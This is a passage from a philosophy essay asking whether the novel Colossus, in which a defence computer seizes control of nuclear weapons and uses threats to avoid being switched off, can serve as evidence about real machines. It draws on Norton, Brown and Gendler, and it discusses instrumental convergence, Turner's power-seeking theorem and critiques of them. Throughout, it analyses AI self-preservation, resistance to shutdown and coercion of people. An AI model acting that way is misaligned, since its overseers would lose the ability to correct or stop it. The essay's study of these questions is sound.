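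No restraint is harder to justify. The designers of a national defence computer would surely want to forbid it from attacking their own country, so the plot requires that they forgot to do so or that their safeguard failed. Either is possible, but Jones assumes it because his ending needs it, and the novel gives no reason to expect it of real designers.

Guardian is not independent evidence that Colossus is typical, because the same novelist invented both machines. Colossus isn't even typical of what its builder intended, since Forbin thought it couldn't ask for the link.

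By thesis 1a, the novel justifies the conditional claim only as far as these premises do. So far as a reader's confidence rests on this argument, it can't exceed her confidence that all the premises are true together, and two of them have no support. The numbered list alone would give her the same justification. The plot helped her write the list, and Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, allows for this kind of benefit. He notes that people in the mathematical sciences don't feel they understand a subject until they have spent "sweaty hours" deriving its results, even results they already know. Someone who works through *Colossus* premise by premise may understand the danger much better and still have no new reason to think it likely.

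The possibility claim is much easier to support. It needs only one machine that engineers could really build and for which hand-over, motive, detection, leverage and lack of restraint all hold, so the typicality premise is no longer needed. Lack of restraint is also easier to grant, because designers do sometimes forget things.

Norton warns that a series of acceptable steps can end in an impossible physical system. A helicopter rotor that pushes a mass *m* of air downwards each second at speed *v* has a lift of *mv*. If its radius is doubled and its rate of turning halved, it moves twice the mass at half the speed, so its lift is still 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*. Repeating this for ever gives an infinitely large, motionless rotor that holds up the helicopter, which is impossible because a motionless rotor moves no air. Similarly, a novelist can lead a reader by easy steps from a computer that tracks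 missiles to one that invents new physics, but the ease of the steps doesn't show that engineers could build the second computer.

### Why the forecast does not follow

The reconstruction ends with an "if". It begins by supposing a hand-over and works out what would happen next, so all it can establish is that a hand-over would lead to the machine using the weapons. To conclude that this will probably happen, a reader needs two further premises:

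9. Some state will probably give a machine sole and irrevocable control of its weapons.
10. The argument from 1 to 8 is strong enough that its conclusion remains probable after allowing for the doubts about 9.

A real leader might find the President's reasons for the hand-over attractive. But Jones could equally have written a President who kept an off switch, though the book would then have ended early. The hand-over in the novel is no evidence that a real one will happen, because the story depends on it.

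The forecast claim could still be true, because "something like this" could happen another way, perhaps through a machine that nobody ever put in charge of anything. The reasons to expect it would then have even less to do with Jones's plot.

### Opposed pairs, and the Culture

Norton thinks any theory of thought experiments must explain why two of them can lead to opposite conclusions. He calls the rival case an "anti thought experiment", though "counter-scenario" is plainer. The theory must identify the error in the failed thought experiment, even if we already know from another source which one is wrong.

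In a 1919 letter to Einstein, Joseph Petzold offered a counter-scenario to the rotating disk, in effect treating the disk as a nest of rings. Each ring moves along its own circumference, so it should shrink in that direction while its radius stays the same. The measured circumference should then be less than π times the diameter, but Einstein had found it to be more. Norton treats these as two arguments with conflicting conclusions, so at least one of them has a false premise or a bad inference. He faults Petzold's argument for assuming that a rigid ring can start to spin and remain rigid, when the contraction would shatter it.

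The Culture novels, which the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks began publishing in 1987, provide a natural counter-scenario to *Colossus*. The Culture is a rich, peaceful society spread across many worlds. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its habitats and spaceships, including its warships. No human could take control back from them, and most people in the Culture would not want to, because they live long, free and comfortable lives.

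The same list of premises shows where the two writers differ. No government handed its arsenal to the Minds in a single ceremony, but they do control the weapons, and nobody could force them to give them up. Banks wrote in a 1994 essay on the Culture that its machines are designed to want to live, so the Minds have a motive to keep running. They would detect an attempt to switch them off long before any human had finished planning it, and they could stop it by force. The premise of no restraint fails, because Minds care about people and like having them around. A Mind in danger would find some way to save itself that didn't involve destroying a city. In *Excession* (1996), some of them still secretly provoke a war with a cruel species because they think it will do good in the long run, but Banks never makes them indifferent to human lives.

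What the machines care about probably matters more than the fact that the Culture has thousands of Minds to watch one another while Colossus has sole control. Colossus also has an equal in Guardian, and the two join forces almost at once.

Colossus would kill to get its way and a Mind would not, but the novels conflict only when a reader of either book assumes its machines are typical and concludes that machines in general are like this. The two typicality premises can't both be true, and both may well be false. Norton could settle the dispute over the disk because physics shows what happens to a rigid ring. Nothing in Jones or Banks shows what real machines will care about, so a reader who finishes both series can see where they disagree but can't resolve it.

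She does have reason to reword the conditional claim, because a single realistic machine with the concerns of a Mind would refute the current version. A safer version is that a machine with sole and irrevocable control of a state's weapons will use them to avoid being switched off *unless its aims or design hold it back*. This is much easier to defend but less striking, and it leaves open whether engineers can build in such restraint and know that they have succeeded.

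### Blaming the wrong premise

Another of Norton's examples shows how a story can mislead people who do spot the problem. Someone cuts a long rod out of a flat metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same size, then sends the rod drifting at an angle towards the slot, with the two kept parallel. Seen from the plate, the moving rod shrinks and slips through. Seen from the rod, the slot moves and shrinks, so it seems the rod can't get through. Both can't be true, so people naturally but wrongly conclude that moving objects don't really shrink. Their mistake is to assume, usually without noticing, that the rod and the slot are parallel from both points of view. They are parallel when seen from the plate, but not when seen from the rod, and the tilt lets the rod pass.

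Norton concludes that a contradiction shows only that something is wrong somewhere. The way the scene is set up may lead people to blame the wrong thing.

*Colossus* draws its readers' attention to the machine, which has a name and a will and makes the last real decision in the book. A reader who wants to prevent the ending is likely to look for a better-behaved computer, which means denying the no-restraint premise. But the plot is also compatible with the lesson that the hand-over should never be made irrevocable. The argument fails without that step too, and a government can refuse to take it without knowing anything about how machines think.

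### One plot, several arguments

Bishop (1999), in *Why Thought Experiments Are Not Arguments*, argues against the claim that a thought experiment is an argument. His example comes from a dispute between Einstein and Niels Bohr. Einstein imagined a box containing a clock that opens a shutter for an instant and lets out one particle of light. Weighing the box before and after would show how much energy had left, and the clock would show when. Quantum mechanics implies that nobody can know both exactly. Bohr answered with Einstein's general relativity. The box shifts in the Earth's gravity during the weighing, which changes the rate of the clock and makes the time uncertain enough to be consistent with quantum mechanics. Bishop concludes that there was one thought experiment and two arguments, so the thought experiment can't be either argument.

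Norton replies that there were two similar thought experiments, Einstein's set in classical space and time and Bohr's in relativistic space and time. Anyone who ignores this difference and counts one thought experiment can also ignore the corresponding difference in premises and count one argument.

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, James Robert Brown and Yiftach Fehige describe the dilemma this creates. If there were two thought experiments, Einstein and Bohr were talking past each other. If there was one, it is hard to see how it could be identical with two different arguments. Bokulich and Frappier, in *On the Identity of Thought Experiments*, report the historian Don Howard's case that Einstein had stopped doubting the uncertainty relations by then and meant the box to show that quantum mechanics is incomplete. They add that a scenario often leaves out so much that it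 fits several arguments, which may be one reason scientists find thought experiments fruitful.

Bishop seems to be right about novels at least, because a plot leaves out far more than a physicist's sketch does. Here is a second argument that fits *Colossus*:

1. A state orders a machine to prevent nuclear war.
2. The surest way to prevent nuclear war is for a single authority to control every missile.
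3. The machine is able to take that control, and nothing in its aims or design stops it.
4. Therefore the machine takes control of every missile.

On this reading, Colossus does what its makers asked, and the mistake is in the order they gave it. The reading doesn't require Colossus to fear being switched off. Both arguments fit the events of the book, and rereading it won't show that either one is *the* argument of *Colossus*. Anyone who says the novel supports a claim should therefore say which argument they mean.

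Whether *Colossus* is one thought experiment or two matters less for the question of evidence than the philosophers' dispute might suggest. Either way, the novel can support a conclusion only through some list of premises, and the reader can check each list separately. Both lists include the premise that nothing restrains the machine, so it is the one most worth investigating.

### Bismuth, wax and machines

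A more damaging objection comes from Norton's own work on induction. Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, points out that Norton believes inductive arguments succeed because of background facts, not because of their form. If one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271 degrees Celsius, a chemist may conclude that all pure bismuth does. If one sample of wax melts at 91 degrees, she may not conclude the same about all wax. The two arguments have the same form, but the first is good because pure samples of a chemical element share a melting point. Norton calls this account the material theory of induction, and he restates it in Norton (2026).

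If Norton is right about bismuth and wax, a reader can't tell from its structure alone whether an inductive thought experiment is good. The reader also has to know the relevant facts, which may not be in the text. This is a problem for his reliability argument, in which he looked for the mark of a good thought experiment in its structure, which anyone could recognise from the text.

Stuart proposes keeping Norton's account of deductive thought experiments. For inductive ones, he says people should reconstruct the step where the argument goes beyond the particular case, so that they can see which fact it relies on. He would give up thesis 1b and the claim that arguments could replace thought experiments without loss. He illustrates what a reconstruction misses with another of Einstein's cases, a magnet and a coil of wire. If the magnet stays still and the wire moves, a current flows. If the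 wire stays still and the magnet moves, the same current flows as long as the relative motion is the same. The physics of the time explained the two cases quite differently. Stuart notes that the imagining stops once the thinker sees that the currents are equal, while Norton's reconstruction starts there and draws a conclusion about the whole theory.

The reader of *Colossus* similarly imagines being in the two leaders' place, rather than consulting a general law, to judge that they would restore the link with missiles already in the air. Her judgment becomes the leverage premise. Norton can reasonably ask why she should trust it, and her answer is that she knows people. So imagining contributes to the argument in a way that a finished list of premises doesn't show.

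The assumption that Colossus is typical is the kind of step Stuart wants people to examine. If every sufficiently capable machine with a task ended up ruthless, one imagined case would tell us as much about the rest as one sample of bismuth tells us about other samples. But if machines' conduct depends on how each one was built and trained, they are more like wax, which varies from sample to sample, and Colossus shows what one way of building and training a machine might produce.

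Jones's first readers had no way to know which it was. Stuart observes that a scientist asked about a famous old thought experiment will often say that it was a good one "at the time, given what was then known". The same goes for novels. The argument drawn from *Colossus* can become stronger or weaker as people learn more about real machines.

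## Looking for a law the mind can see directly: Brown's Platonism

Norton holds that people can get nothing out of a thought experiment except what they put in as premises. James Robert Brown argues in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* that there are a few exceptions, which let people perceive a law of nature directly, with the mind's eye. If a novel could do this for a law about machines, its readers would have evidence that did not depend on the novelist's word or on a list of premises.

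### How anyone could see a law

Brown starts from mathematics. Mathematical Platonists believe that numbers and sets exist outside space and time, whether or not anyone thinks about them. The logician Kurt Gödel held that people have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". He accepted that this perception can mislead people, as eyesight can.

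Brown also needs laws of nature to be abstract. David Hume thought that a law was only a regularity that people have noticed and come to expect. Brown objects that every book in Bob's office might happen to be in English, now and forever. Visitors would expect English books and never be wrong, but no law of nature would require the books to be in English. He prefers a view that David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley developed independently, on which a law is a connection between properties. If it is a law that ravens are black, then being a raven makes a thing black. In Tooley's version, properties and the connections between them exist outside space and time, as numbers do for a Platonist. The connections could have been different, so another possible world might have white ravens.

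If people can perceive some abstract things, and laws are abstract things, then perhaps people can perceive laws. Brown thinks this happens in thought experiments. In a real experiment, someone has to look at a thermometer or a piece of litmus paper. Brown believes some thought experiments have a similar moment, when the thinker sees the law itself as well as picturing the falling stones. Norton agrees that the thinker pictures the stones but thinks everything else is inference.

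Brown calls these cases "Platonic", and he thinks there are very few of them. A Platonic thought experiment must destroy an old theory and establish a new one at the same time. Einstein's youthful thought experiment about catching up with a beam of light raised a problem for the physics of his day but didn't provide a replacement. Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones is Brown's favourite example because he thinks it did both.

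### Weights add and colours do not

Brown gives two reasons for thinking that people know Galileo's result a priori. First, nobody collects new data between believing Aristotle and believing Galileo. Second, the result is not a truth of logic. The speed at which bodies fall might have depended on their colour, with red things falling faster than blue ones. Galileo's reasoning could not refute that theory, because sticking two red things together does not make a redder thing.

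Weight is an *extensive* property because it adds up when objects are joined. Two 50-kilogram bodies make one body of 100 kilograms. Colour and temperature are *intensive* properties, since two bodies at 50 degrees do not make one body at 100. Brown points out that Galileo's reasoning works against any theory on which speed depends on an extensive property, such as height or volume. On any such theory, joining a slower body to a faster one would make the pair both faster and slower than the faster one alone. Brown thinks this conclusion goes so far beyond what people have observed that it cannot have come from experience.

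Brown is right that the reasoning generalises, but this seems to support Norton's view. Anyone can replace "weight" with "height" and repeat the same steps, and a pattern of steps with a replaceable term is what Norton means by a logic. Galileo's positive law also needs the assumption that nothing else, such as colour, affects the speed of fall. Norton can list that as a premise, while Brown has to say that people see it is true.

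### How would anyone know they had misperceived?

Grundmann, in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*, doubts that a lack of new data makes knowledge a priori. He imagines a hiker who wants to know whether she can jump across a stream. She pictures the jump and gets the right answer without measuring anything or reasoning from premises, but only because she has had years of practice with her own body. Simplicio's judgment that a slow stone would hold back a fast one may also rest on past experience. Even if it doesn't, it might come from an inborn feel for how objects move.

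Grundmann also rejects the step from perceiving sets to perceiving laws. Being able to perceive some abstract things doesn't mean people can perceive others, just as they can see some light but not ultraviolet. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, whereas the laws of nature, on the view Brown adopts, hold only in some. To know which laws hold in this world, a person has to know something about this world, and she can't learn that by perceiving abstract things. This seems to be the most serious problem for Brown, and it comes from his own theory of laws. Grundmann adds that if people could perceive laws, it would be odd that physicists have had to discover nearly all of them in laboratories.

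Critics often object that nobody understands how a mind could have access to things outside space and time. Brown answers by comparing intuition with ordinary sight. People knew that grass was green long before anyone knew about photons or the retina, and nobody can yet fully explain how brain activity becomes conscious experience.

Norton accepts that people could trust their eyes before they understood how eyes work, but he thinks Platonic perception differs from eyesight in how we can judge its reliability. Even a small child learns that she can't see with her eyes covered and sees badly in dim light. With Platonic perception, Norton writes, people have "nothing whatever comparable to tell us when we perceive or misperceive". If two people intuit opposite laws, neither can check by looking again under better conditions.

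Brown tries to answer Norton with examples from mathematics. A drawing of squares stacked like a staircase can convince people that 1 + 2 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2. The usual proof is by induction, which shows that if the formula holds for one number, it also holds for the next. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see induction in the picture, about half say yes and the rest firmly deny it. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter.

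Brown's bolder example is about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many points there are on a line. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. In 1986 the mathematician Christopher Freiling argued that it is false by imagining two darts thrown at random at a line. Brown reasons that no argument from the accepted axioms could show the hypothesis is false, so anyone who reaches that conclusion must have had an intuition. Norton replies that the informal argument about darts could easily contain extra premises, and he doesn't think it refutes the hypothesis anyway.

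Brown admits that he doesn't know at which point the intuition about Freiling's darts occurs. He compares the intuition to the skill of chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones by looking but can't say what they see. A chicken-sexer can find out how often she was right once the chicks grow up, but nobody has such an independent check on Freiling's darts.

### What in a novel could be a law

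Most of *Colossus* does not suit Brown's purposes because it is a series of particular events, whereas a law connects properties. Imagining those events is only the ordinary picturing that Brown and Norton both accept.

The machine's character doesn't reveal a law either. Colossus is ruthless and sure of itself, but Jones's story doesn't show that being a computer makes a thing ruthless. Being able to imagine a gentle computer doesn't rule out such a law, because laws on Brown's account could have been different. The problem is that *Colossus* doesn't expose a contradiction in an existing belief, as Galileo's tied stones did in Aristotle's theory of falling bodies. Someone who believes that defence computers will always obey their builders can finish the book without finding that she has contradicted herself.

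The forecast claim can't be a law, because it depends on what particular governments decide. Brown doesn't suggest that people can intuit such decisions.

### Almost any goal is a reason to stay switched on

The novel's background contains a better candidate. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any efficient system with a goal would tend to develop the same few secondary aims. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises him, it would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody would have to program these aims in, because being disabled would stop a system's progress towards almost any objective. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this *instrumental convergence*. He claimed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise their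 chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations.

The idea has some of what Brown admires in Galileo. People tend to find it obvious as soon as they hear it, without observing any machines. It also seems to generalise in a similar way, applying whether the machine is calculating digits of π or defending a country. It fails for some goals, such as being switched off, just as Galileo's reasoning fails for colour.

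Whether the claim is a law of nature depends on what "agent" means. If an agent is by definition something that always takes the best means to its goal, the claim is about ideal choosers, and mathematicians can prove or refute it. Brown could say that people perceive this mathematical truth, but it would not be a law of nature. If "agent" means the machines that engineers build, the claim might be false, and nobody could know that it is true without knowing something about those machines.

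Grundmann suggests a more modest explanation of why such ideas seem obvious. Suppose Smith sees his colleague Jones driving a Ford and concludes that someone in the office owns one. Jones is only renting the car, but another colleague does own a Ford. Smith's belief is true and reasonable, but most people would say that he doesn't *know* it. Grundmann thinks they can tell because they have mastered the concept of knowledge. Similarly, anyone who understands what it is to have a goal can see that being unable to act usually makes the goal harder to achieve.

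### The theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that yields as much reward as possible. The model represents being switched off as a state the agent can never leave.

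Suppose a machine can either let itself be switched off or stay on and then settle permanently in state A, B or C. Its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters.

1. Take any reward function that makes "off" the best of the four states.
2. Swap the rewards of "off" and A. The machine now does best by staying on and going to A.
3. Swapping the reward of "off" with that of B or C instead also makes staying on the best choice.
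4. So for every reward function that favours "off", there are three that favour staying on.

The numbers could stand for any goal, from paperclips to world peace. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for larger environments. When the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, most reward functions favour keeping more options open.

They also define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

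Turner and colleagues present this as an answer to people who think that fears of power-seeking machines come from treating computers like humans. In their model, the tendency comes from the layout of the environment. But the theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and reward depends only on which states the agent visits.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, which real machines may not do.
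- The environment has the right symmetry, so that one set of options contains a copy of another.
- "Most" is a count of reward functions. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and they might choose one of the minority that favour being switched off.

Turner and colleagues make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale, and they leave it to later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner takes this up in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

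### Staying alive and keeping options open

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow asks what to expect of Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. He objects to models in which the agent's desires can't depend on which act it chose. A machine that wants to calculate π might prefer not to stop to turn humanity into spare parts, and a model should allow for that preference.

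Gallow proves that when Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the acts are. He does find some biases when there are more acts or a series of choices. She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, that preserve her present desires, or that give her more choices later. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. She will very probably wait on the first day, because nearly all of her possible plans begin with waiting. Gallow and Turner's group broadly agree on this point.

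But having more choices isn't the same as staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so a Sia who picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation and concludes that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair".

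Colossus may be closer to Turner's model than to the roulette game. It sits inside a mountain where nobody can touch it, so few gambles could destroy it, and switching it off would end all its choices at once. Staying on is therefore nearly the same as keeping its options open. This gives some support to the assumption that Colossus would have a motive to resist.

Having such a motive doesn't mean a machine would launch missiles, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's show that machines would seek power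 to the point of catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar objection about shutdown, that what serves one of an agent's goals may not serve its goals taken together.

There are doubts about other parts of the argument too. Gallow considers preserving one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require it. None of these criticisms shows that machines will let people switch them off. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which tests language models for such behaviour, accepts that the philosophical criticisms "do not dissolve the safety concern" but argues that they change what evidence is needed.

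### Whether insight or proof does the work

Omohundro and Bostrom persuaded many people before Turner's group proved anything, which seems to favour Brown. He warns against assuming that people must have been following a hidden argument just because someone later wrote one down. People judge which of two men is bigger by looking. A scientist could reach the same verdicts by counting molecules, but this wouldn't show that everyone else had been counting molecules.

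This may be a good account of how people came to believe the idea, but it doesn't show that they were entitled to. "A machine with a goal will try to survive" and "a machine with a goal will try to keep its options open" sound about equally obvious, and most people probably wouldn't have noticed a difference. People needed models with explicit assumptions to see that one can be true without the other. This is the problem Norton described. Finding the idea obvious gave people no way to tell which version to believe. Insight helped them choose what to try to prove, but they needed the proofs to justify believing it.

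Once there is a proof, *Colossus* can't make the theorem any more certain, but it can give the reader a case to apply it to. The plot does this better than the usual summary of it. When the two leaders cut the link to Guardian, Colossus keeps running but can do fewer things, so it fights over its options before anyone threatens its existence. A reader who noticed this in 1966 would have had a more accurate idea than "machines want to live", though she would have had to work out for herself that it might apply to machines with other goals.

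On the most generous version of Brown's view, *Colossus* lets readers see that a machine with a task has a reason to resist losing the means to carry it out. That supports the motive premise, which the possibility claim and the conditional claim both use. It leaves the no-restraint and typicality premises unsupported, and it does not support the forecast claim.

Hardly any novel would fit Brown's theory. Häggqvist (2007) objects in *The A Priori Thesis* that the theory covers only a very small class of thought experiments. To belong to that class, a novel would have to refute an existing belief and establish a single replacement, in a way that readers could see without taking the author's word for it. Good novelists usually leave more than one interpretation open. A novelist could still give a character a short argument as rigorous as Salviati's, but only that passage would qualify, and it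 would work equally well without the rest of the book.

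## Asking what imagining the scene adds: Gendler's account

Norton, Brown and Tamar Szabó Gendler agree that people picture a scene when they run a thought experiment, but only Gendler thinks the picture itself can be a reason to believe the result. She holds that people often find an answer by imagining a particular case, and that they are sometimes entitled to believe it because they found it that way. Novel readers spend hours imagining particular people and events, so on her account *Colossus* could be evidence in a way that a list of premises would not capture. She requires this kind of imagining to be reliable, and the novel meets that condition in some scenes but not in others.

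### The stubborn Aristotelian

Gendler's argument in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* starts from the weakness in the falling stones argument that Heck also pointed out. A stubborn Aristotelian could say that two stones tied together are still two bodies, so the pair has no natural speed of its own. He could also say that they become one heavier body when the string is tight enough and stop being one when it works loose. These replies are odd but consistent, and someone working only from Salviati's premises would have no good reason to reject them.

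Someone who pictures the stones does have a reason. She can imagine loosening the string or replacing it with a dab of glue, and she can't believe that the stones would speed up or slow down as she did so. She believes that how stones fall doesn't depend on whether people count them as one thing or two, though she has probably never put this into words. Gendler thinks that imagining the particular case lets her use that belief anyway. Norton quotes Gendler's description of this as "a sort of constructive participation on the part of the reader", who finds out what she would expect by asking herself.

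Gendler builds on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that some thought experiments teach scientists about their own concepts. According to Norton, one of Kuhn's examples, from Galileo, forces Aristotelians to distinguish average speed from speed at an instant, which they had treated as one idea.

*Colossus* does something like this to the idea of security. The President likes the machine because it is impregnable. A secure thing is normally one that strangers can't interfere with and its owner can, like a house with a locked door, and these two features occur together so often that people use one word for both. Once Forbin seals Colossus in its mountain, it has only the first feature, because whatever keeps a saboteur out also keeps Forbin out. A reader who sees this may stop thinking of security as a single good quality that a weapon can have more or less of.

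Norton largely agrees with Gendler that thought experiments can reform concepts. He denies that this makes them more than arguments, because arguments reform concepts too. Bertrand Russell, for example, changed the concept of a set with an argument. It had seemed obvious that for any property there is a set of all the things that have it. But this fails for the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. If the set of all such sets is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians had to change what they meant by a set, without anyone needing to picture anything. Norton also points out that many thought experiments reform no concepts and only demonstrate a result within a theory.

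Norton has a harder question for Gendler about choosing which premise to give up. He accepts that a contradiction doesn't settle this, but he has yet to see thought experiments do any better, and in his case of the rod and the slot the picture leads people to drop the wrong premise. If constructive participation has a special power to find the right one, he wants to know how people can tell when they are using it well. Camilleri (2014), who starts from Gendler's work, suggests that an argument takes shape while a person works through the case, but that the person needs skill to judge which of their assumptions are relevant to it. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Norton, who could ask how the person knows they have the skill.

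Norton can state the lesson about security in one sentence: if nobody can tamper with a machine, nobody can repair it. Anyone who understands that sentence has all the justification she needs to believe it. Forbin's story adds none, though it may have led her to think of the lesson.

### Elephants, a bicycle and green paint

Gendler gave a fuller answer in *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived* (2004). She asks readers to think of a neighbour's living room and judge whether bright green walls would clash with the carpet, whether four elephants would fit comfortably without the furniture, and whether, with only one elephant there, they could turn a bicycle without falling off.

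Most people can answer, usually by picturing the room with the elephants in it rather than by calculating from the room's dimensions and the size of an elephant. Gendler uses the term *quasi-observation* for forming a belief by inspecting a mental image instead of by inference. The belief is new, since nobody has wondered about it before, and it is about the actual world.

Norton could write down the sizes as premises, but that wouldn't show that people had been calculating. Brown made the same point about judging which of two men is bigger. The dispute then depends partly on psychology, and Gendler cites psychologists. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of objects made from cubes, and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. People took roughly a second longer for every sixty degrees between the angles. They seemed to be turning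 one of the objects in their heads at a steady speed.

Gendler also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who thinks bodily feelings steer people's choices when they imagine the consequences. In one of his group's experiments, people drew cards from four decks, two of which paid well but lost players more in the long run. As the game went on, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck. Patients with damage to part of the front of the brain did not, and kept choosing badly. Other researchers have since argued that healthy players consciously knew more about the decks than Damasio's group thought. Either way, the sweating was useful only because the players had already lost money on those decks.

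Gendler accepts that quasi-observation is fallible, but says it can justify a belief in contexts where it usually gives right answers. Norton wanted a mark of success that any reader could find in the text, whereas for Gendler reliability depends on who is imagining and what they are imagining. A decorator's image of green walls is better evidence of how they would look than an image formed by someone who usually misjudges paint colours, even if both images are equally clear.

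This is also a fair answer to Norton's question of how anyone could tell. People can measure the living room or paint the wall, and after enough attempts they know how far to trust themselves. Norton complained that nobody could check Platonic perception in this way. But the answer works only for subjects where someone has done the checking.

### Where the practice comes from

Mach's "instinctive knowledge" explains why people's mental images behave like the world. He admired a thought experiment that the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin published in 1586. Stevin imagined draping a loop of string, with fourteen equal balls spaced evenly along it, over a wedge with one slope twice as long as the other. Four balls rest on the long slope, two on the short one, and eight hang underneath.

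1. Suppose the loop starts to slide. As each ball moves into the place of the next, the arrangement looks the same as before, so the loop has the same reason to keep sliding and will go round for ever.
2. That is absurd, so the loop stays still.
3. The eight balls underneath hang symmetrically and pull equally on both sides, so Stevin can cut them off without disturbing the balance.
4. Therefore four balls on the long slope balance two on the short one.

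Stevin has found out how much easier it is to hold a load on a gentler slope. Mach thought that people are sure of step 2 because of experience they have never analysed. They have handled ropes and necklaces all their lives, and none has ever started going round by itself.

Two more recent accounts are similar and rely on mental models, like the picture of the fork, the plate and the knife. Nancy Nersessian proposed that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell reasoned this way about electromagnetism. Nenad Miščević thinks that visualising a scene lets people use knowledge of space and shape that they couldn't state. Some of that knowledge may be inborn. If so, it was presumably still trained by the experience of ancestors who needed to judge distances.

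In *The Role of Imagistic Simulation in Scientific Thought Experiments*, Clement (2009) asked scientifically trained experts to think aloud about whether a weight hanging on a spring would stretch it more if the coils were twice as wide. A mathematician who was not an expert on springs pictured both springs and said that the wider one felt looser, but that he was very unsure. He then compared the wire to a long rod bending under a weight. When he pictured a spring bending that way, its coils got further apart towards the bottom, which he knew real springs don't do.

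After nearly half an hour, the mathematician imagined a spring with six-sided coils and then one with square coils, and realised that each side would twist the next. The wire does twist, and engineers regard this as the main source of the stretch. His hands moved as if they were twisting a rod while he talked. Clement concentrates on this one man and admits that gestures and reports of imagery are not infallible signs of what goes on in someone's head. But the case is hard to describe as a disguised argument from premises that the mathematician already had in mind.

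Nobody had shown him a square spring, though he had presumably bent and twisted plenty of wire. Clement calls this the "extended application" of habits of seeing and handling things, and it raises the question of how far such habits can be extended beyond the situations in which people learned them.

### Scenes about frightened officials

Like Davies's account, Gendler's gives readers of *Colossus* good grounds for trusting their judgement of the human scenes. Most readers have seen someone in charge ignore an expert's doubts because he wanted to be rid of a problem, so they can imagine the President handing over the missiles. Readers who have worked under a bad manager will recognise the mood when Forbin's colleagues try to disable the warheads in secret.

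Readers have less experience to draw on for the scene with the missiles in the air, because hardly anyone has had only a few minutes to save a city. They have to extend what they know about smaller threats, which can mislead them even about human beings. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked psychiatrists to predict how many people would obey an experimenter who told them to give another person what seemed to be electric shocks, up to the highest level. The psychiatrists expected about one in a thousand. In his first reported experiment, twenty-six of forty men went to the highest level.

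The psychiatrists imagined wrongly because they underrated how much people give way under pressure. Readers who make the same mistake will expect the two leaders to hold out longer than they really would, so correcting for it makes the leaders' surrender more believable. Surrendering is also the less demanding choice, since they give up some secrets to save a city. By Gendler's standard, imagining this scene justifies a fairly confident belief that real leaders would restore the link, which supports the leverage premise in the reconstruction of the plot.

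### Scenes about the machine

The scenes about Colossus itself look similar on the page, and a reader finds them as easy to follow as the President's part of the story. But she is again using human psychology, and here she applies it to a computer. When the machine asks to talk to Guardian, she may think of a prisoner who hears someone tapping in the next cell. When the leaders cut the link, she expects anger. Kupri's death looks like spite and the destruction of Los Angeles looks like revenge.

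People do this with much less encouragement than Jones gives them. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed thirty-four students a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, and many told a story about a bully and a pair of lovers. Colossus, by contrast, has a name, gives orders and talks about love.

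Gendler (2007), in *Philosophical thought experiments, intuitions, and cognitive equilibrium*, helps explain why they can't easily stop. She draws on the psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate. A concrete case can trigger automatic responses that an abstract description of the same thing does not, so the same person may answer the two versions differently.

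A well-known puzzle shows the effect. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and are asked which ones they must turn over to check a rule such as "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Most get it wrong. When Richard Griggs and James Cox tried it on forty students in Florida in 1982, none chose the right cards. But when the cards showed drinkers' ages and what they were drinking, and the rule was that beer drinkers must be over nineteen, twenty-nine of the forty got it right. The logic was the same, but the students were familiar with under-age drinking. The concrete version helped because it triggered a response they had learned through practice with this sort of problem.

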